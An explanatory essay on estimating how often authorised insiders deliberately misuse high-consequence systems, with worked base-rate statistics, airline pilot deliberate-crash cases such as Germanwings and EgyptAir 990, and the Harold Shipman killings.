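# How often authorised insiders deliberately misuse high-consequence systems

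## What is being counted, and how a rate is made from very few events

Airlines, hospitals, pathogen laboratories, nuclear plants, armies and, more recently, the companies that build powerful AI have to trust some of their staff with systems that could kill many people. Nearly all of those staff do their jobs, but occasionally one deliberately uses the system to harm others, as the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner did when he flew it into the French Alps in March 2015. Anyone who decides how widely to share such a system therefore needs to estimate how many of every thousand people with access will do this in a year.

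The answer is a *base rate*, which is how often an event happens in a defined group per unit of exposure, before anyone knows anything about the individuals in it. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for events to occur, measured in units such as flights, reactor-years or person-years. A *person-year* is one person holding access for one year. Nobody has yet observed the planner's own thousand people, so the rate has to come from a *reference class*, a group of past cases that the planner considers similar enough to stand in for them. The rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. Deciding which events and exposure to count is much harder than the division, and when events are this rare, adding or removing a single case can double or halve the result.

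### Who is an insider, and what is misuse

An *insider* is a person whose job or role gives them legitimate access to a system at the time of the act. *Deliberate misuse* is intentional harmful use of that access, which excludes error, negligence and illness without intent. A *high-consequence system* is one through which a single act can kill many people or do comparable damage. The *severity threshold* is the least harm an act must cause to be counted. *Reach* is the greatest harm one person could do with the access they hold.

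Security researchers usually use a broader definition. Nurse, Legg and colleagues, in *A critical reflection on the threat from human insiders*, find that most definitions share a common core, in which a trusted person (an employee, contractor or business partner) uses privileged access for an unauthorised purpose and harms the employer. This covers fraud and the theft of trade secrets as well as sabotage. Some researchers also include careless staff, who cause breaches far more often than malicious staff do. A rate that counted all of these would be high, but a planner could learn almost nothing from it about how often insiders kill.

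An episode at Gaborone airport shows how much the count depends on the wording of the definition. Early on 11 October 1999, an Air Botswana captain boarded a parked ATR 42, a twin-turboprop airliner, and took off alone. According to the Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of air accidents, he flew for about two hours, asked over the radio for people including his girlfriend and the country's president, and said he was going to crash into aircraft on the apron. He then hit the airline's two other ATR 42s at 200 knots. He was the only person killed. Airline sources said the company had grounded him for medical reasons and would not reinstate him.

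His intent is clear, because Reuters' *Air Botswana pilot dies after crashing his plane into two others* (1999) reports that he had warned the authorities he meant to kill himself. But he no longer had permission to use the aircraft. Birns, reporting for *Flight International* at the time, described a theft, and a year later Pinkham wrote that the pilot "broke into and stole" the aircraft. He had an insider's knowledge of the airport and the aircraft, but he was not an insider under the definition above, though he would be under one that covers anyone who has *or once had* authorised access.

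The severity threshold matters just as much. Only the pilot died, so a threshold that requires a victim other than the perpetrator would exclude the case, but one based on destroyed aircraft would include it, because three were destroyed. He also put others at risk. Birns reports that he first threatened the premier's residence, and that the crash happened in front of a terminal where people were waiting to board. The rate depends too on the measure of exposure used as the denominator. He was not operating a passenger flight and had no valid medical clearance, so a denominator of passenger flights or of medically cleared pilots would exclude him. Counting him in the numerator while leaving everyone in his position out of the denominator would inflate the rate.

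The BEA, the French air-accident investigation bureau, nevertheless included him in a table of 12 earlier events since 1980 in its final report on Germanwings, published in March 2016. Its preliminary report had mentioned only six other crashes (PropertyCasualty360, 2015). The list grew because the criteria broadened. The final report included intentional manoeuvres, events in which investigators could not rule one out, and events in which a crew member's mental disorder affected the safety of the flight, but it left out terrorist attacks. The count from this same search also depends on the minimum number of deaths required. Five of the twelve events killed nobody, five remain with a threshold of 20 deaths, and two remain with a threshold of 100.

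### From a count to a rate

In a hypothetical country, 2,000 people operate the floodgates of large dams at any given time. Over 20 years, that makes 40,000 person-years of exposure. If two operators deliberately open the gates and kill people downstream in those years, the observed rate is 2 divided by 40,000, or 5 per 100,000 person-years.

Estimating how far luck could have shifted that figure requires a model of how such events arrive, usually the *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. It is like dividing the 40,000 person-years into tiny slices, each with the same tiny chance of containing an event. If the expected number over the whole exposure is m, the probability of seeing exactly k events is exp(−m) × m^k / k!. With m equal to 2, a country would have about a 14% chance of seeing no events and about a 5% chance of seeing five or more,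 with the same underlying rate in both cases.

The exact 95% interval is the range of values of m that fit the observed count. At its lower end, the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed is 2.5%, and at its upper end, the probability of a count at least as low is also 2.5%. For a single observed event, solving 1 − exp(−m) = 0.025 gives a lower end of 0.03, and solving exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025 gives an upper end of 5.6.

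| Events seen | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | about 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | about 9 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | about 4 |

For the dams, dividing both ends of the interval by 40,000 person-years gives 0.6 to 18 events per 100,000 person-years. The planner with a thousand people can expect 0.05 events a year, or one every 20 years, but the interval runs from one every 165 years to one every five and a half.

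A rate has to be converted into a probability. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short NASA note by Adams (2017), addresses the confusion between the two with the example of land that has a flood rate of one per hundred years. The chance of at least one flood in a decade is 1 − exp(−10/100), or 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% obtained by multiplying the rate by ten years. For the planner, the same formula gives a 4.9% chance of at least one event in a year and 39% over ten years, where multiplication would give 50%.

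These estimates depend on the two Poisson assumptions, that events are independent and that their rate is constant, which may not hold for human behaviour. One operator's act may give another the idea, in which case events cluster and the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows. Employers also tighten their screening after a disaster, so a rate averaged over 20 years may be too low for the years of lax screening and too high for the stricter ones.

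### When the count is zero

If the severity threshold is raised to a hundred deaths, and neither of the two floods killed that many, the count and the observed rate both drop to zero. It would be wrong to conclude that the true rate is zero, but the *rule of three* gives an upper limit for it. If the true rate is r and the exposure is n, the Poisson probability of seeing no event is exp(−r × n). Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives r × n = 2.996, so the limit is very nearly 3/n. Any higher rate would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. For the dams, the limit is 3 in 40,000 person-years, or 7.5 per 100,000.

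This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% in one tail. Splitting the 5% between two tails, as the table above does, would give 3.7/n, and a one-sided 99% limit would be 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* argues for choosing the confidence level to suit the purpose, at least in small early trials.

Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it can assign an unobserved effect a higher frequency than the effect really has. The dam figures show the same problem, since the ceiling for floods with a hundred deaths is 7.5, while the observed rate for all deadly misuse was 5. A ceiling of 3/n depends only on the amount of exposure. Lowering it to one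 per million person-years takes three million person-years without an event, which a thousand people would need 3,000 years to accumulate. A clean record in a small workforce is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even the nuclear industry's record, which includes no mass-casualty event, supports only a ceiling on the rate.

### What a prior contributes

Bayesian statistics gives a best guess rather than a ceiling by combining the data with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the rate beforehand. Adams gives the common formula for events over time: (events + 0.5) / exposure. It comes from the Jeffreys prior, here a gamma distribution with parameters 0.5 and 0. After the data are included, the parameters become events + 0.5 and exposure, and the distribution's mean is the first divided by the second. For the two floods this gives 2.5 in 40,000, or 6.3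 per 100,000 person-years. For the floods with a hundred deaths it gives 0.5 in 40,000, or 1.3 per 100,000 person-years.

Adams presents this prior as one that builds in little belief about the rate. That is fair with nine events, when the added half makes up about 5% of the estimate. But its share rises to 11% with four events, a third with one, and the whole estimate with none. Adams also notes a classical method that replaces zero with a third of an event, and a flat prior would add a whole event. The best guess for an empty record can therefore vary threefold depending on which convention the analyst chooses, so it should always appear beside the 3/n ceiling. A planner who knows the rates in similar occupations could build a better prior from them, though people may then dispute which occupations are similar enough.

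### Per person or per opportunity

Adams separates failures per demand, such as a starter motor that does not turn over, from failures per hour of running. Insider misuse can similarly be counted per shift or per person-year. If each floodgate operator works 200 shifts a year, the 40,000 person-years contain 8 million shifts, so two events make a rate of one per 4 million shifts, or one per 20,000 person-years. A villager below the dam who wants to know tonight's risk needs the rate per shift, while a planner about to authorise a thousand people needs the rate per person-year.

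Either rate can easily be converted into the other while the number of shifts per person stays fixed, but the two give different forecasts once that number changes. Suppose the dam authority halves everyone's shifts and doubles the number of operators, keeping the total number of shifts the same. The expected number of floods stays the same if misuse comes from an impulse that may arise on any shift, but it doubles if misuse comes from a few people who already intend it and wait for an opportunity, because twice as many people now have access. Two past events are too few to show which explanation is right, so choosing a unit means making an assumption about motive that the count does not support. Units can also mislead because they cover different numbers of insiders. A flight with two pilots on duty exposes passengers to two insiders, while a reactor-year covers the whole staff of the plant.

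### Missed events, wrong verdicts and three counts

*Ascertainment* is how completely and correctly deliberate acts are recognised and recorded as deliberate. The intervals above allow only for chance. If investigators recognise only half of all deliberate acts, the true rate is about double the recorded one, and the 95% interval does not account for the difference. The rule of three also assumes that every event is recognised. When investigators recognise only a share s of events, the probability of an empty record becomes exp(−s × r × n), and the ceiling rises to 3/(s × n). At a share of one half, the ceiling for dams rises from 7.5 to 15 per 100,000 person-years. The count falls when investigators file a suicide as a mechanical failure and rises when a court mistakes an accident for murder.

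*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries. If 99% of a population reports none, crime is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% leaves the question open. Insider incidents also often go unreported. Nurse and colleagues cite a Kaspersky survey in which companies told nobody outside the firm about 59% of them. That figure covers corporate incidents in general and should not be applied to mass killing, since an employer cannot keep an airliner crash quiet. Even in aviation, though, the BEA found that information on similar earlier events was limited and hard to obtain.

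The choice of which profession to study can also introduce bias. Researchers tend to study a profession because one of its members did something notorious, so its count starts at one. They rarely study professions with the same access but no scandal. A reference class chosen this way tends to overstate the danger, most of all when the notorious case is the only one.

When some verdicts are doubtful, a practical remedy is to make three counts. The *strict* count includes only events that an official body has established as deliberate. The *middle* count adds events that the evidence strongly suggests were deliberate, whatever the official finding. The *broad* count adds those that remain open. The BEA's criteria include intentional manoeuvres, which belong in the strict count, and events that investigators could not exclude, which belong in the broad count. They also include mental disorder,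 but all three counts omit those events unless there was also intent to harm. Suppose that the dam country, besides its two established cases, has one flood that almost every expert attributes to the operator and two that nobody has explained.

| Count | Events | Rate per 100,000 person-years | 95% interval | With half an event added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 5.0 | 0.6 to 18 | 6.3 |
| Middle | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 to 22 | 8.8 |
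| Broad | 5 | 12.5 | 4.1 to 29 | 13.8 |

The broad rate is two and a half times the strict rate, but chance alone makes the strict rate uncertain across a 30-fold range. With so few events, the shortness of the record matters more to the planner than the arguments over individual verdicts, which can take up years of an inquiry. Those arguments matter more as counts grow. With 200 established cases and 300 doubtful ones, the broad rate would still be two and a half times the strict one, but the interval around each would extend no more than about 15% either side, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the doubtful cases.

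## Airline pilots who crashed their own aircraft

Airliner crashes are good cases for trying out the strict, middle and broad counts because a government almost always investigates them. The best documented is Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 that left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on the morning of 24 March 2015. All 144 passengers and six crew died.

### Germanwings 9525

The BEA reconstructed the flight from its flight data and cockpit voice recorders. Half an hour after take-off, at 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot that he was leaving the cockpit. Within half a minute of the door closing, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, far below the mountains ahead. During the descent, which lasted about ten minutes, he did not answer repeated calls from air traffic controllers, the French air defence service and the crew of another aircraft. He also did not respond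 when someone outside the door pressed the buzzer, called on the cabin telephone, knocked, and finally struck the door hard.

The co-pilot changed the target speed several times during the first half of the descent, and the microphones picked up his breathing until seven seconds before impact, so he had not simply collapsed at the controls. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was away, he had also set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet more than once, without altering the aircraft's path. The BEA thinks this may have been a rehearsal.

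The co-pilot, who was 27, had suffered severe depression with suicidal thoughts early in his training, between August 2008 and July 2009. The aeromedical doctors who certified him knew about it, and from 2009 his medical certificate was to become invalid if the depression returned. They examined him regularly, for the last time in July 2014, and noticed nothing that gave them reason to refer him to a psychiatrist.

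Five months later he began seeing doctors about poor sleep and impaired vision. Eye specialists found no physical cause for the vision problems. In February 2015 a private physician diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder, and a psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. On 10 March the same physician suspected psychosis and referred him for hospital treatment. Two days later the physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash. None of these doctors told the airline or any authority, although the BEA believes they probably knew his profession. German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public outweighs a patient's right to confidentiality.

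Germanwings therefore knew only what the co-pilot chose to pass on. He forwarded some of his sick notes but not the one covering 19 days, and the colleagues investigators interviewed had noticed nothing worrying about him in the preceding months. Even with sound judgement, he would have had reasons to keep quiet. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, he had no insurance that would replace his income, and losing his licence would have ended the career he wanted.

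The diagnosis remains uncertain, partly because his relatives and private doctors refused to be interviewed. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought that a psychotic depressive episode fitted the evidence. The BEA nevertheless classed the crash as deliberate flight into terrain. Because this is an official finding of intent, the crash belongs in the strict count, whatever illness lay behind it.

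### The locked door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. A team advising the US Secretary of Transportation considered whether stronger doors might create new safety problems, and judged those risks small compared with the risk of an intruder. In case the pilots lose consciousness, cabin crew can enter an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay unless someone in the cockpit refuses. The option to refuse protects the flight if a hijacker forces the code out of the crew, but it is safe only if the person in the cockpit can be trusted. On the Germanwings flight, the pilot in the cockpit crashed the aircraft deliberately.

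In March 2012, a JetBlue captain had to be kept out of the cockpit during a flight from New York to Las Vegas. He had begun talking incoherently about religion and told his first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. When he left for the lavatory, the first officer brought an off-duty captain into the cockpit to help fly. According to the BEA, the flight's captain then tried to get back in with his code, and passengers held him down until the aircraft landed in Texas.

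A locked cockpit door gives control to whoever is inside when trouble starts. A list of crashes shows only the cases where the person inside was the threat. It leaves out any hijacking that the door prevented, so an airline cannot use it to judge whether the door has prevented more deaths than it has caused.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant enters whenever a pilot leaves. A European task force supported the rule that July but noted that it might let additional people into the cockpit. German pilot and cabin crew unions suggested that the rule could be abolished. The BEA also examined one operator's design in which a second barrier closes off the area around the toilet, so the cockpit door can stay unlocked while a pilot is out.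 This design would not have prevented the crash, because the pilot still in the cockpit can lock the door.

### Sorting the twelve earlier events

Five of the twelve earlier events in the BEA's table were fatal crashes of passenger flights. The other seven are excluded below, because a case counts only if a pilot on duty crashed, or may have crashed, a passenger flight on purpose and other people died. Five of those seven, including the JetBlue flight, landed safely after a crew member, in one case a flight attendant, became confused, frightened or belligerent. The other two were the Air Botswana captain's flight in an empty aircraft and the 2001 crash of a cargo DC-3 in Alaska, which killed its two pilots. Toxicologists found cocaine in the DC-3 captain's body, but nothing in the table suggests the crash was deliberate.

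Two of the remaining five belong in the strict count with Germanwings. In August 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc ATR 42 disengaged the autopilot and flew into the ground, killing 44 people. Moroccan investigators found that he did it deliberately, though a pilots' union disputed this. In November 2013 the captain of a flight by LAM, Mozambique's national airline, was alone in the cockpit after his co-pilot went to the toilet. He selected lower altitudes three times while someone knocked to get in, and the plane crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. The official inquiry attributed the descent to the person it believed to be the captain. The LAM crash happened 16 months before Germanwings in very similar circumstances, but the European recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit came only after Germanwings.

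Japan Airlines flight 350 is harder to classify. In February 1982, seconds before landing, the captain pushed the control column forward and cut the power while his co-pilot tried to pull the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea short of the runway and 24 people died. The captain had schizophrenia, and a Japanese government commission concluded that his actions resulted from a mental problem. He clearly made the movements himself, but deliberate misuse also requires an intention to harm, and the commission's explanation leaves that in doubt. The crash fits best in the middle count, though a stricter reader could exclude it.

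EgyptAir flight 990 dived into the Atlantic in October 1999, killing 217 people. The relief co-pilot was alone in the cockpit when he disengaged the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The captain returned and repeatedly asked him to help pull up, but he kept pushing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the co-pilot's control inputs but did not determine why he made them. Egyptian officials argued that a mechanical fault in the tail caused the crash. The recorded behaviour is strong evidence of intent, but no official body established intent, so this crash also belongs in the middle count.

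SilkAir flight 185 is the weakest of the six cases in the middle count. In December 1997 its two recorders stopped one after the other, and the Boeing 737 then dived from 35,000 feet into an Indonesian river, killing 104 people. Indonesian investigators found no technical fault that would explain the crash and did not determine a cause. American investigators considered deliberate action by a pilot the most likely explanation, but a Los Angeles jury later blamed a part in the rudder system. A reader who finds the jury's view credible would move the case to the broad count, lowering the middle count to five.

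In three of these five crashes, a second pilot was at the controls or got back to them but could not prevent the deaths. The Japanese co-pilot had only seconds to respond, and the EgyptAir captain was fighting a man who also had working controls. A rule that keeps two people in the cockpit may therefore do more against a pilot who waits to be alone than against one who acts beside a colleague. Crashes alone cannot show how much a second person helps, though, because they omit every attempt that a colleague defeated. CNA's *US report into China Eastern crash suggests fuel cut, cockpit struggle* describes one such attempt from 2023, which did not end in a crash. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to cut its engines, days after taking psychedelic mushrooms.

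### Three crashes without an official answer

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Radar showed it turning back across the Malay Peninsula, and automatic satellite signals indicated that it flew on for hours and ended in the southern Indian Ocean. Malaysian investigators reported in July 2018 that someone had probably made the turn manually. They had neither flight recorder and could not determine the cause, identify who made the turn, or rule out a third party's involvement.

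China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737, fell from cruising height into a mountainside in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB analysed the flight data recorder for the Chinese authorities and released the results in May 2026 in response to a public records request. Regan (2026), in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, quotes the central finding that the fuel switches on both engines moved from run to cutoff at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, so an accidental knock is an unlikely cause.

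Jeff Guzzetti, a former US crash investigator, told CNA that the control wheel moved back and forth during the roll as if someone were resisting it. He thought this suggested a struggle but did not prove one. David Soucie, a safety analyst quoted by Regan, argued that pilots who had cut the fuel by mistake would have tried to restore it, and he found no sign that anyone did. However, the flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, so it does not show what happened to the switches afterwards.

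The cockpit voice recorder kept running on its battery. According to Sofokleous10's *Νέα δεδομένα για τη συντριβή Boeing 737 στην Κίνα* (2026), American investigators recovered four audio files, passed them to China and kept no copies. The same article notes that China's aviation regulator had earlier rejected accounts of a deliberate act. It also cites an expert who finds the data more consistent with human intervention than with a double engine failure, but insufficient to prove intent or identify a culprit. China has published no final report, and Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch* found that it had given no public update for more than two years.

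Fuel switches are also central to the crash of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that hit a medical students' hostel in Ahmedabad about half a minute after take-off on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) summarises its findings. The two switches moved to cutoff one second apart, and one pilot asked why the fuel was off while the other denied touching the switches. The switches then returned to run, which the China Eastern data does not show, but the engines began to restart too late. The bureau cautioned that it was too early for definite conclusions.

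The Indian Express's *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes two main explanations. One, which Western media first reported widely, is that a pilot moved the fuel control switches. The other, favoured by many Indian pilots, some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers, is a catastrophic electrical or systems failure. The flight data recorder shows that a cutoff signal occurred, and Financial Express explains that the engine control unit's separate memory might reveal where the signal came from. In July 2026 the government said that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). This finding makes it less likely that the switches slipped, but it does not rule out a false electrical signal.

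In February 2026 an Italian newspaper wrote that the final report on the Air India 171 crash would blame an almost certainly intentional act. Hindustan Times' *‘No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe’* reports that the investigating bureau called such reports incorrect and speculative and said it had reached no final conclusions. The captain's 91-year-old father has said there is an attempt to blame his son and has asked the Supreme Court for an independent judicial inquiry. ABC Color's *La India prevé concluir en un mes la investigación del accidente* (2026) reports that the court said the preliminary report insinuates nothing against the captain. The article also claims that the cockpit recording proved neither pilot touched the fuel switches, but a pilot's denial on the recording cannot prove that.

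The Federation of Indian Pilots, also a petitioner before the court, wrote to the investigators at the end of November 2026 about an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022. NDTV's *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था AI-171 वाला* describes photographs of a scorched power panel, which engineers reportedly replaced that year. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports that the federation wants independent specialists to examine the aircraft's whole technical history before anyone draws conclusions. The federation does not claim that the fire caused the crash.

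The final report on Air India 171 has missed several dates. In February the Supreme Court gave the investigators three weeks, and in May the aviation minister expected the report to take about another month. The government later promised the court a sealed draft in the first week of October (IANS, *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules*, 2026). On 18 November it told the court it needed two to three more weeks (James, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026). Around the start of December, *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (Eastern Eye, 2026) described the report as still awaited, with no publication date.

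All three crashes go into the broad count only, although the evidence differs greatly between them.

### The rates

| Crash | Deaths | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | Strict | Official finding of intent |
| LAM, 2013 | 33 | Strict | Official finding against the captain |
| Germanwings, 2015 | 150 | Strict | Official finding of intent |
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | 24 | Middle | Captain's actions certain, intent to harm doubtful |
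| SilkAir, 1997 | 104 | Middle | Investigators disagreed |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | 217 | Middle | Co-pilot's inputs found, reason not determined |
| Malaysia Airlines 370, 2014 | 239 | Broad | Cause undetermined |
| China Eastern, 2022 | 132 | Broad | No final report |
| Air India, 2025 | 260 | Broad | No final report |

Airlines worldwide made roughly 10 million scheduled departures a year around 1980 and nearly 40 million in 2019, before the pandemic cut traffic sharply. Adding up the years from 1980 to 2025 gives about one billion flights. This is a rounded estimate, not an official total, and could be wrong by 10% or 20%.

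The number of pilot-years can be estimated from the number of flights. The Germanwings co-pilot flew on 35 days between the start of December 2014 and the crash, usually making two to four flights a day, which amounts to about 220 to 450 flights a year. Long-haul pilots make far fewer. If the average pilot makes 200 flights a year, a billion flights with two pilots each represent ten million pilot-years.

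Staffing levels provide a rough check on the estimate of ten million pilot-years over 46 years, which implies an average of about 217,000 pilots. Germanwings employed about 780 pilots for 62 aircraft, or nearly 13 per aircraft. At that ratio, 217,000 pilots would fly about 17,000 airliners, which is plausible because the world fleet grew from under 10,000 to more than 25,000 during the period. The estimate of pilot-years is still less certain than the estimate of flights and could easily be off by a third.

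With these round numbers, each crash adds 0.1 to both the rate per 100 million flights and the rate per million pilot-years, so one column can show both.

| Count | Crashes | Rate per 100 million flights, or per million pilot-years | 95% interval | With half an event added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Broad | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.7 | 0.95 |

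The middle count corresponds to one crash in about 170 million flights. A planner with a thousand people who behaved like airline pilots would expect one event every 1,700 years, with an interval from about 770 to 4,500 years. Those people would also need similar safeguards, because the pilot rate already reflects selection by airlines, medical examinations, and the presence of a colleague beside them for most of their working lives.

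The Germanwings case gives some reason to prefer the rate per pilot-year, though one case cannot settle the question for the whole profession. The co-pilot waited until he was alone and may have rehearsed on an earlier flight, which suggests a settled intention more than a sudden impulse.

If the Indian investigators find that a pilot deliberately shut off the fuel, the strict count would rise from three to four and its rate from 0.3 to 0.4, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.0. The middle rate would rise to 0.7, and the broad rate would not change. If they find an electrical failure, only the broad rate would change, falling from 0.9 to 0.8. All these changes are small compared with the uncertainty due to chance.

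The same verdict affects the death toll much more. The three strict cases killed 227 people, including the pilots responsible. Adding Air India would bring the total to 487. The three unresolved crashes killed 631 people, more than the other six combined, so any estimate of how many people pilots have deliberately killed depends mainly on unresolved cases.

### Why the share of deaths has risen

Deliberate crashes can make up a growing share of airline deaths even if they kill no more people than before. The six crashes in the middle count killed 572 people over 46 years, or about 12 a year. Those 12 deaths would be 1% of the total if accidents killed another 1,200 people a year, but nearly 5% if better aircraft and training reduced accident deaths to 240.

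Airlines have made flying much safer since 1980, but many of the improvements depend on the pilot wanting to survive. On the Germanwings flight, an automatic terrain warning with an instruction to pull up sounded for the last 25 seconds. It was designed for crews who had lost track of the ground, but the co-pilot was flying into it deliberately.

The rate may have fallen. Four of the six crashes in the middle count happened before 2000, during about 300 million of the billion flights. The rate was therefore 1.3 per 100 million flights in the earlier period and 0.3 in the later one. If the true rate had stayed constant, at least four of the six would have fallen in the earlier period about 7% of the time, so the decline is suggestive at best. Including the three unresolved crashes would raise the later rate to 0.7 and remove much of the difference. The share of deaths in any single year is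 close to meaningless, because one crash of a large airliner can kill more people than all the other crashes combined.

### Suicides in small aircraft

Private flying offers a larger sample. *Aircraft-assisted pilot suicides* (Vuorio and colleagues, 2014) reports 24 pilot suicides among 7,244 fatal accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012, or about one in 300. Comparing this with airlines requires a rate per pilot-year. About 600,000 people held American pilot certificates in those years, so there were roughly 12 million pilot-years and 2 suicides per million pilot-years (interval 1.3 to 3.0). The middle rate for airline pilots is less than a third of that.

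The denominator includes many people who rarely fly, so the rate for active private pilots is probably higher. Investigators may also miss some suicides, because small aircraft usually carry no flight recorders and a suicide without a note can look like an accidental loss of control.

Few of these pilots killed anyone else. In a later series of nine American cases, only one passenger died. If one suicide in nine kills somebody besides the pilot, the rate for such cases is about 0.2 per million pilot-years, below the middle rate for airlines. Nine cases are too few to establish that airline pilots are more dangerous, and the aircraft may explain the difference. A private pilot who wants to die can take off alone, but an airline pilot almost never can, so crashing at work would kill everyone on board even if he had no wish to harm them.

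How far the airline rate applies to other systems depends on the pilots' motives. If most of them mainly wanted to die, the rate is weak evidence of how often insiders misuse systems that cannot easily be used for suicide, but it is stronger evidence if they wanted to kill others. Investigators have rarely been able to establish the motive because the pilot is dead.

### Did one crash lead to another?

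Several of the crashes happened close together. The Air Botswana captain crashed at Gaborone 20 days before EgyptAir 990, and the LAM, Malaysia Airlines and Germanwings flights were lost within 16 months. This does not show that one pilot copied another, because random events also cluster. There are only nine airliner crashes, three of them unresolved, so researchers measuring imitation have had to look at small aircraft.

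Vuorio and colleagues (2018) found that pilot suicides in American private flying increased for a year after the attacks of September 2001. There were 24 suicides in 20 years, an average of 1.2 a year. At that constant rate, a given year would have four or more about 3% of the time, and the chance of at least one such year in 20 is about 50%. The finding is more credible than the 50% figure might suggest, because the year after the attacks is a more natural choice than a year picked for its high count, but it still rests on a difference of a few deaths.

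*Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* (Laukkala et al., 2018) compared the two years after that crash with the five years before it. American records contained three pilot suicides among 454 fatal accidents after the crash and six among 1,292 before it. The share was 1.4 times as high in the later period (95% interval 0.3 to 4.2), which the researchers considered normal variation. German records contained no pilot suicides in either period.

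The result is also compatible with a substantial imitation effect. At the earlier rate, about two of the 454 later accidents would have been suicides, and only a count of six or more would have stood out clearly from chance. If imitation had doubled the true rate, the count would have reached six only about one time in four.

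## Doctors and nurses who killed their patients

Killings by doctors and nurses can be hard to detect, because a patient's death rarely surprises anyone and the doctor who certifies the cause may be the killer. An airliner crash, by contrast, becomes public within hours, even if the official finding on its cause takes years. Medicine fits the definition of a high-consequence system awkwardly, because an injection kills one person, and a doctor or nurse can match the toll of an air crash only by killing repeatedly without anyone noticing.

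### Harold Shipman

In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a general practitioner in Hyde, near Manchester, of murdering 15 of his patients. The government then set up a public inquiry under a High Court judge, Dame Janet Smith. The Shipman Inquiry's *Sixth Report* (January 2005) gives the results of its first phase. Her team examined 888 cases and closed 394 on compelling evidence that Shipman was not responsible. Among the rest, Smith found that he had killed another 200 patients between March 1975 and June 1998. She suspected him in 45 more deaths, and in 38 the evidence was too poor to form a view. The strict count is therefore 215 deaths and the broad count 298, using the same sorting as for the airliner crashes.

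They did not cover Shipman's first hospital job, at Pontefract General Infirmary from 1970 to 1974, where Smith at first saw no evidence of killing. In January 2004 a former student nurse read that Shipman had died in prison, realised they had once worked on the same ward, and told the police how many deaths she remembered there. Inquiry staff searched tens of thousands of microfiche records but found medical notes for only 28 of the 133 patients whose deaths Shipman had certified in those years. Smith finally estimated that Shipman killed about 250 patients between 1971 and 1998, of whom she could identify 218, according to the National Archives' *The Shipman Inquiry*.

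The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003) explains how Shipman escaped notice for so long. In England and Wales a single doctor could certify a cause of death, and if the doctor filled in the form properly, nobody checked whether it was true. Many of Shipman's patients died so suddenly that no honest doctor could have claimed to know why. He should have reported those deaths to a coroner, but he named a cause himself. The four local registrars had no medical training, and none of them saw all his certificates because each kept her own register. In 1996 registrars twice asked for advice because he had written only "natural causes", and the General Register Office wrongly told them to accept it.

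Cremation also required a second doctor to confirm the cause of death and a medical referee at the crematorium to give authorisation. But the second doctor was a colleague who trusted Shipman and almost never spoke to the family, who might have contradicted his account. One referee authorised the cremation of 176 of Shipman's patients, 107 of whom he had killed. She handled about 2,000 deaths a year, and Smith did not think she should have been struck by the number of Shipman's cases. In 1971, the year Shipman began killing by Smith's final estimate, a government committee concluded that the risk of secret homicide was negligible.

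Mortality figures would have been of limited help in identifying Shipman. Statisticians later applied a monitoring chart to deaths among general practitioners' patients from 1993 to 2000, a period in which he murdered at least 142 people. The chart flagged 3.3% of the doctors, including Shipman, though he was not the most extreme case. Investigators found no cause for concern about the others. At that rate, a health service monitoring 1,000 doctors would have to investigate 33, even if none was a murderer. In simulations, the chart detected a doctor who killed ten patients a year 82% to 97% of the time, but only after seven years of monitoring.

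Linda Reynolds, a doctor at another practice in Hyde, eventually became suspicious and took her concerns to the coroner in March 1998. Patient Safety Learning's *The Shipman Inquiry* notes that the police investigated but failed to uncover the crimes. Shipman went on killing until June.

### Moving on to the next employer

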